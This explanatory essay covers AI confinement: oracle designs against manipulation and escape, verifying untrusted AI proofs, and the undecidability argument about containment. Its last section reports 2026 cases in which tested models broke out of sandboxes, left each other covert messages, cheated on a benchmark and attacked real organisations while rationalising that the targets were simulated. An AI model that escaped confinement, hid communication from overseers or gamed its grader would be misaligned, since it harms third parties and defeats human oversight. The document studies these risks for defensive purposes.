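Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists several methods of capability control and several of motivation selection. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, capability control includes boxing, incentives, tripwires and "stunting", which means limiting the AI's abilities or information.

The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four ways to shape an AI's aims. With direct specification, developers write the goals or rules. With indirect normativity, they specify a process by which the AI works out what its values should be. Domesticity gives the AI modest goals, such as only answering questions. Augmentation starts from a mind with acceptable motives and makes it more intelligent. A simulated human brain, for instance, would probably have human desires at first.

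Bostrom's two categories can be combined. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports that Bostrom asked which set of methods suits the situation, rather than which single method is best. An oracle, for example, combines a box with a modest goal. The box is easier to inspect than the goal, because people can look for network cables but can't yet read an AI's goals reliably.

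Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed two oracles. One restricts what the AI can say, and the other removes its reason to say anything manipulative. Their model assumes that the AI is arbitrarily superintelligent and cares only about its reward, that escaping would give it the highest possible reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead to its escape. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always gives such an answer.

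### Answers from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe, which in the extreme case are just "yes" and "no". People could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though it is hard to see how they would estimate this for a superintelligence.

The operators reward the oracle according to what happens after they act on its choice. Suppose they list five companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week. Under the reward rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. The reward has to depend on that one answer alone, because an oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

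Two oracles could cooperate in the same way. Suppose people think that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The design therefore works best for questions that people can break into steps, checking each step before asking about the next.

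With Yampolskiy's safe questions alone, a hostile AI choosing among 20 treatments might name the one that would cause a catastrophe, whereas an oracle that wants only its reward would name the one most likely to work by the end of the episode. But the oracle has no reason to care what happens after that. It would earn the full reward for a treatment that cured patients within the year and gave them cancer ten years later, so people still have to keep such treatments off the list.

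Armstrong and O'Rourke also found a way to ask an oracle which of several research projects to fund, even though nobody would know how well the unfunded projects might have done. People fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice does, which they may judge subjectively. A project looking for a lasting solution to alignment could use this method, but it would have to pay for two lines of research each time. The method would work only as well as people could judge alignment research, because the oracle is rewarded for impressing them.

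This oracle can also make its own answers come true. If investors hear that it has named a company, they may buy the shares and push the price up. The best questions are therefore ones where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. A random process decides whether anyone will see each answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally the answer goes to an automatic system, which waits for the true result and rewards the oracle for accuracy, and the operators never see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as I × S, where I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise, and S is the accuracy score.

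The score has to be highest, on average, when the oracle reports its true expectation. Minus the square of the error is one such score. If the oracle thinks a number is equally likely to be 4 or 8, its expectation is 6. Answering 6 gives an average squared error of 4, while answering 8 gives an average of 8.

Suppose 1 per cent of answers go unread, and people ask how many flu patients a city's hospitals will admit in January. To keep the numbers simple, let the accuracy score run from 0 to 100. The oracle might compare three answers:

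| Answer | Reward if unread (1%) | Reward if read (99%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best forecast | 90 | 0 | 0.9 |
| An exaggerated forecast, to alarm people | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A message that would persuade people to release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The persuasive message never earns the oracle anything, because the oracle is already off if people read the message, and the message is a useless forecast if they don't. The oracle therefore gives its best forecast every time, and people get to read roughly 990 of every 1,000. Each forecast describes what the oracle predicts will happen if nobody sees its answer.

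An oracle that cared only about its reward would rank the answers the same way whatever the chance of an answer going unread, as long as it was above zero. But a chance of only 1 per cent leaves little margin for error about what the oracle wants. Suppose it also valued being free after the episode, and the persuasive message was certain to work if anyone read it. On a scale where a perfect forecast earns 100 points, sending the message would be worth 0.99 times the value of freedom, and the honest forecast would be worth 0.9 points. The oracle would send the message if it valued freedom at even 1 point. If half the answers went unread, it would have to value freedom at more than 90 points to send the message, but people would lose half the answers they asked for.

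The design also needs a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. An answer that exploited a bug in the scoring software could earn full marks without being true, and nobody would notice because nobody would read it.

### Forecasts that change the future

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, it influenced customers and investors, and the actual profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company actually made 7.8. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people read did not, because it was predicting what profits would have been if no one had read them.

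Rewarding the network for the predictions people read would have removed this error, but it would also have taught the network to make predictions that came true because people read them, which is worrying. For the same company, it would have learned to predict 10.5, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The prediction would have been accurate, but announcing it would have raised the company's profit by three quarters. A more capable oracle with more freedom in its wording could presumably choose among several predictions, each of which would come true if announced.

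*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should be self-negating. If the counterfactual oracle forecasts 800 flu admissions and the city responds with a vaccination campaign, there may be only 500. The forecast was wrong about what happened, but it was useful because people could prevent some of the admissions. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people would never have to leave a real answer unread.

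### What a counterfactual oracle can't be asked

The scoring system has to be able to grade an answer that nobody has read. This rules out vague questions and questions about events that would happen only if people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment when the answer goes unread.

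Researchers with 20 treatments, one of which works, could still use the oracle. They could ask it to forecast the results of all 20 trials together, and commit to running every trial if the forecast went unread, which would happen 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise they would run only the trial that the oracle expected to succeed. On average they would need about 1.2 trials (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1), compared with 10.5 if they tested the treatments in random order. But they must actually be prepared to run all 20 trials, or the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate.

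People couldn't ask the oracle to invent a twenty-first treatment in the same way, because if nobody reads the design, nobody makes the drug and there is no result to score. The oracle only makes forecasts, so people have to supply the plans. A forecast for 2060 would also be awkward, because the scoring system would have to survive until then to deliver the reward.

When an answer goes unread, people can't put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expected that, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. People would have to leave 1 per cent of the answers unread, and these might include the warning they most needed.

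### Proofs from an untrusted author

Both designs rely on assumptions about the oracle's goals, but some answers can be safe to accept whatever those goals are. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) imagined an untrustworthy genie in a bottle and proposed asking it for messages that a machine could check automatically, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

An AI helped produce that proof almost sixteen years later. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if this is true, the number of primes up to any point stays as close as possible to its expected value.

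On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that both versions passed checks.

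Claude wasn't confined and Alpöge guided much of its work, so the proof isn't a test of whether an AI can be confined. But it shows that people can safely rely on an answer too long for anyone to read. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met. They can do this because they don't have to take a stranger's proof on trust, and they don't have to take an AI's proof on trust either.

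AI has also made such proofs much quicker to write. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 years of work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What a machine check guarantees

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. A program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. If the kernel works properly, the theorem follows from the axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude hadn't assumed anything extra.

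The kernel might have a bug, and a hostile AI would have good reason to look for one. Lean had a bug of this kind in 2026, so the people checking the proof ran it through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The shortened version passed six kernels in a five-hour run. These layers are much more independent than identical nested virtual worlds, though a flaw in the logic they share could still defeat them all.

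Lean files are also programs, so opening one could do harm before anyone has checked the mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem inside a sandbox, a confined part of the computer, because code written by an AI could in principle delete files. For the Riemann proof, the checkers used an exported copy that contained only the steps of the proof and couldn't run anything.

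A valid proof can still carry a hidden message, because there are countless ways to write the same proof. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes showing people only the answers that pass a check, but concedes that an AI can still influence people by choosing which valid answer to give. A cautious project could leave the proof in the box and let out only the kernel's verdict, a single bit that people could trust.

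They would then know that the theorem was true but not why, and mathematicians usually want the reasons too. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account of the Riemann proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page second draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. To finish the account, Rubinstein has to study what the AI wrote, which a project that released only the verdict would have to forbid.

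### Why people must still read the theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what people think it does. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

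Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is worse, because the proof then passes every check. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might assume so.

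Even experts can miss a detail in a formal statement. When David Loeffler first announced a statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, it didn't exclude the point s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there. If that value had been 0, as Loeffler and Stoll recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the statement would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission didn't make the statement false, and the current version excludes the point anyway.

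Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines, including the list of axioms, that a person has to read to know what the Riemann proof establishes, instead of 17 million. This reduction depends on Mathlib, whose definitions people have examined for years. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 further lines because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions.

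Letting an untrusted AI write those definitions would be risky. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of a theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the theorem's terms, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of that code carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, presumably because most accidental errors would make it false. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an AI trying to mislead people would choose an error that left the statement provable.

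### Medicine, policy and engineering

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *how much friendliness is enough* called the Riemann hypothesis a special case because it is purely mathematical. A proof checker's kernel can reject a false proof without anyone getting hurt. Testing individual cases provides weaker evidence than a proof. Before 2026, computers had confirmed the hypothesis for more than ten trillion zeros, but mathematicians still didn't regard it as proved. A drug trial also tests individual cases, perhaps a few thousand patients. It takes years, exposes the patients to the drug before anyone knows the result, and may miss harms that appear later or in people unlike them.

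Policy advice is even harder to check. A government can't run the same decade both with and without a new tax, and its citizens may disagree about which result was better. The advice can also change what it describes. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this performativity and treats it as a basic problem for oracles.

Engineering lies in between. An AI could prove that a bridge design will bear a given load in a mathematical model, but the model might leave out corrosion or the soft clay under one pier. Software is a better candidate because the proof can be about the actual program people run. If people can write down exactly what a program must do and must never do, an untrusted AI could supply both the program and the proof. This would make a long program much safer to accept, but the proof wouldn't cover any requirement they forgot to write down.

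The same limit applies to alignment, the problem that confinement is meant to gain time to solve. Nobody has written a definition of an aligned AI that Lean could use, so people can't yet ask a confined AI for a proof that some design is aligned. They could ask for something narrower, such as formally verified software for the box itself. The proof might rule out every storage channel described in its statement, but any covert channel that nobody had thought to describe would still be open.

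## The argument that containment is uncomputable, 2016 to 2021

People can sometimes prove that a particular program is safe, but nobody can build a test that works for every program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued from this that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They published a revised version in a journal as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). In *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society, where two of the six researchers worked, announced that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". If containment were mathematically impossible, that would seriously undermine Yampolskiy's hope of using it to gain time.

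### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square. What it reads and its current internal state determine which rule it follows, and the rule specifies what to write in the square, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Some states make it stop. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it, much as a laptop can run whatever program its owner installs.

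Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run for ever, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number. For some programs, nobody knows whether they will stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If it stops when it finds one, it will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they haven't proved that there are none.

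The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can always determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called Halt. We could then use it to build a program, G, that takes the text of any program p and uses Halt to check whether p would stop when run on its own text. G then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When G is run on its own text, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it can't be a procedure that always gives the right answer.

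Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. This doesn't make every case of it hard, since anyone can see that the countdown stops.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), where R is an AI's program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence might be the state of the whole world. The function returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE otherwise. They show that anyone who could compute Harm for every program could also solve the halting problem. Alfonseca told Motherboard that this method, reducing one problem to another, is standard in theoretical computer science.

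Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, once T has stopped, runs a routine that certainly harms people. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm therefore goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine. This means that

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on input I.

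A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether T stops for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so there is no perfect harm-checker. If T were Pérez-Acle's even-number program, for instance, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

The proof is correct. It shows that any procedure for checking whether a program will do harm when run on a given input must give a wrong answer, or none, for at least one program and input. It doesn't show how many programs cause such failures, or whether they include any AI that people would want to build.

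The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the core of the argument comes from Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 Rice proved a similar result for every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

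To get from the theorem to the claim in their title, Alfonseca and colleagues also need to assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. The superintelligence could then run HaltHarm with any T, so predicting its behaviour would mean predicting the behaviour of every possible program.

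### What "containable" means in the proof

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A computer sealed in a vault doesn't meet this definition because the vault also blocks harmless actions. Confinement in Lampson's sense limits what a program can affect, which doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

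The 2021 version assumes that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly and that experts are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The theorem rules out a general test that would guarantee a correct decision. This counts against Chalmers's plan to inspect an AI and release it if it seems benign, but it supports Yampolskiy's rule that people should never release one. The proof also relies on confinement, since it treats T as harmless only because T is isolated.

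Pérez-Acle's results give another reason to block channels rather than try to predict leaks. He considers a rule, close to Lampson's problem, that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it holds. If a rule only forbids a particular action, someone who watches for long enough will catch every program that breaks it. But no procedure can confirm every program that breaks the rule about secrets, or every program that obeys it. Two outputs that have matched so far may differ later, and a program that has stopped producing output may only be slow. Lampson's masking avoids this problem because the customer determines what goes into the channel.

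Prediction becomes necessary again once people want to use a confined AI's output. If the AI writes a program to search for new drugs, as Turchin suggested, somebody has to decide whether the program is safe to run, and no general checker can decide that correctly for every program.

### Rejecting what can't be verified

A checker can be useful without classifying every program correctly. It can permit only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can reject some safe programs. The Linux operating system already uses such a checker, the eBPF verifier, for small programs that extend its core.

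Iyad Rahwan, one of the six researchers, said in the Max Planck Society announcement that people wouldn't know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. People could address this worry by setting a time limit and rejecting any program that the checker hadn't approved by then.

A reliable checker, one that never certifies an unsafe program, will also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program for any reliable checker. The program runs the checker on its own code and does something forbidden only if the checker certifies it as safe. A reliable checker can't certify it, so the program never does anything forbidden and is safe. A person who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and see that the program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*,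 prove a related limit for AI checkers. On their definitions, an AI that is accurate and trusted at verifying whether programs reach harmful states can't also be a human-level reasoner.

If a checker rejected only such contrived programs, people would lose very little. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and methods that never made a mistake certified 98.2 per cent of them for safety. A cruder rule rejected any program that contained the forbidden operation, even in a part that would never run, and it did worse as programs grew. Among very small models of programs, it admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

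Alfonseca and colleagues expect the loss to be much greater for a superintelligence. They accept that formal verification can prove programs correct, but only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. People want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They think this requires an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. A checker that approved only programs proven safe might therefore reject nearly all the useful ones.

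They may well be right, but this is a forecast about which programs will be useful, and the theorem doesn't establish it. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that any fixed, reliable verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it can't certify systems even if they comply with the rules. Hasan proposes that each system come with its own proof. An AI able to write millions of lines of machine-checked mathematics might supply such proofs for much larger programs than people could. People would still have to define harm precisely enough for a proof to be about it.

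### Arbitrary programs and designed ones

CSER mainly objected that developers don't have to judge arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could likewise design an AI that is easier to verify and doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER added that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

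Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, which has since come to illustrate CSER's point. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves the most symbols of any machine that has the same number of states and eventually stops. Recognising busy beavers is undecidable in general. In 2021 the best known machine with five states took 47,176,870 steps, and people had tried and failed to prove that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine beats the best known one. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines are much harder, but people solved this case by studying particular machines.

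Yampolskiy (2022), who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, also accepts the limitation. He writes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "but only for arbitrary programs". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks "we would be toast" if people had to control a machine that might as well have come from outer space, but that fortunately this isn't the task.

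Yampolskiy replies that in practice the AI may be an arbitrary program. A leading AI conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop at most 100, so he infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1 per cent chance of building the first general AI. If they are ten times as productive as other researchers, their chance rises to about 9 per cent, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of "an arbitrary AI". He had already made this estimate in *On Controllability of AI*. At most, it shows that the developers may not have designed the AI with safety in mind. A carelessly designed AI is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying it. It might be far too complicated to verify, as most of today's large neural networks are. CSER also accepted that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees.

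In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest building AIs only from components proved safe, combined in ways that keep them safe. They also describe a filter for any AI that is guaranteed to halt. A judging program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the system produces only outputs that the program accepts. The hard part is writing a judging program that captures what people want.

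The guarantee can also fail if people run the AI in a loop, as they do with agents, because the loop may never stop and the judge assesses only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues therefore propose forcing the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. Their journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but forcing an AI to stop only makes it possible in principle to check whether the AI is aligned, and doesn't make it aligned.

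An AI that people had verified might later rewrite itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that, if self-modification is unrestricted, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. This matters for an intelligence explosion, which might consist of many such changes. But Gumbau Mezquita says the result needn't apply if people allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which would somewhat limit the AI's ability to improve itself. A project trying to gain time might welcome that limit, since Turchin considers preventing unlimited self-improvement the main way to confine an AI.

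### Finite memory and time limits

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself for ever. In principle, a checker could therefore run any program until it stopped, did harm or repeated a state. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger one, which people would then have to check too.

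Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time, because no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. This is true, but a developer with one confined AI doesn't need an algorithm that works for every other system.

A time limit is more practical than a memory limit. Whether a program will do something forbidden within an hour is decidable, because a checker can run it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can't be much faster than this in the worst case if it is always right. He tested eight checkers on programs that ran the checker on their own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The checker that watched for the whole period was always right, while the seven faster ones were always wrong. With a limit of 1,024 steps, for example, the program written to defeat a checker that watched for half the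 period did the forbidden thing at step 515.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. The longest had 24 instructions, and short tests caught nearly all the unsafe ones among them:

| Steps the checker watched | Unsafe 24-instruction programs it wrongly permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
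| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded only in the 2021 version that approximate solutions might, at best, leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". People already live with imperfect guarantees, as the researchers acknowledge, since nobody has proved that a new smartphone app won't start a nuclear war. But a low error rate on ordinary programs provides little assurance about a program that a hostile superintelligence wrote to defeat the checker. Hiding the checker's code would make such a program harder to write, though Yampolskiy was right to want protocols that stay secure even if the AI has read a full description of them.

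Pérez-Acle's result about time limits is a reason to prefer confinement to prediction. A sandbox that runs a program for the whole period and blocks any forbidden operation takes about as long as the fastest checker that is always right. If people want to use an AI for five years, perfectly predicting its behaviour could take about five years on similar hardware, so they might as well run the AI in a sandbox and block forbidden operations.

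The box can block only operations that somebody has specified, such as opening a network connection, and "harming humans" isn't a single operation that a computer can intercept. For example, if an AI recommends a treatment that later causes an epidemic, inside the box it only prints the treatment's name.

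## Containment failures that AI companies disclosed in 2026

A sandbox protects people only if somebody sets it up correctly and notices when it fails. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that AI models had escaped from test environments that were supposed to be closed, and that some had then broken into other organisations' computers.

### Where companies still isolate their models

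Chalmers and Yampolskiy imagined an AI that would start out in a box and be let out only after long study, if at all. Companies now routinely connect their widely used models to the internet. ChatGPT and Claude can search the web, and as agents they can run programs and act in their users' accounts. This is roughly what one would expect from Vinge's argument about competition.

Strict isolation is now mainly limited to some kinds of training and testing. OpenAI runs many of its models' actions on isolated virtual computers, but it turns off internet access only for some tasks (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests have no internet connection (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

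These tests need isolation because testers ask an AI to break into something. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to find a secret hidden on another machine. To measure everything the model can do, testers also switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using it for hacking. The box is then the main protection for outsiders. Babcock and colleagues wanted containment for this kind of testing.

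### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, then searched for the benchmark's solutions.

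They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also used accounts on four other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the events didn't affect its customers' data.

An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an OpenAI team saw signs of this within days. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know what those signs meant. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and agents were online again by 8 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access, and its investigators connected the two events the next day.

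The agents were mostly supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving one another messages in the installation service. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel. A confined AI normally has no one to receive its messages, but these agents could receive each other's. The set-up also broke his rule of transitivity, because the installation service was neither trustworthy nor confined.

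OpenAI blamed the models' behaviour as well as the flaws. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and many turned to cheating. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face even though this did not raise their scores. A few agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in.

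OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring for these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also stopped using the research model, built more isolated sandboxes and paused some training of models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

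### Anthropic's models and three outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

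| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target, including user data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed malicious software it had published, and a security firm's database | Reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation |
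| An internal research model | One company's application, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

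Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the tests badly and the models had reasonably assumed that real systems were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

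Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the transcripts with the evidence altered. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on, and that they had pursued a narrow task recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

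Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Outside testers must now keep the internet off by default and check that the sandbox is closed before every test. They must also confirm that the task can be solved and tell the model what is off limits. These are ordinary precautions, and several would probably have prevented the incidents.

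### Disclosures in August

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two more cases. Irregular had told the company in late July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's misconfigured tests. In one test, a model had broken into a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target.

The other case came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the institute ran its exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The tests began on 25 July, and the institute noticed the activity three days later and contained it within about an hour. Nobody had tried to seal this environment, so it wasn't a failure of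 confinement, but it does show why testers are tempted to leave environments unsealed, since they learn more when an exercise resembles a real attack.

Two days later, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that Meta was investigating. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular's spokesperson called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta published much less than OpenAI or Anthropic had, and the radio journalist Huo (2026) described its statement as "very brief and vague".

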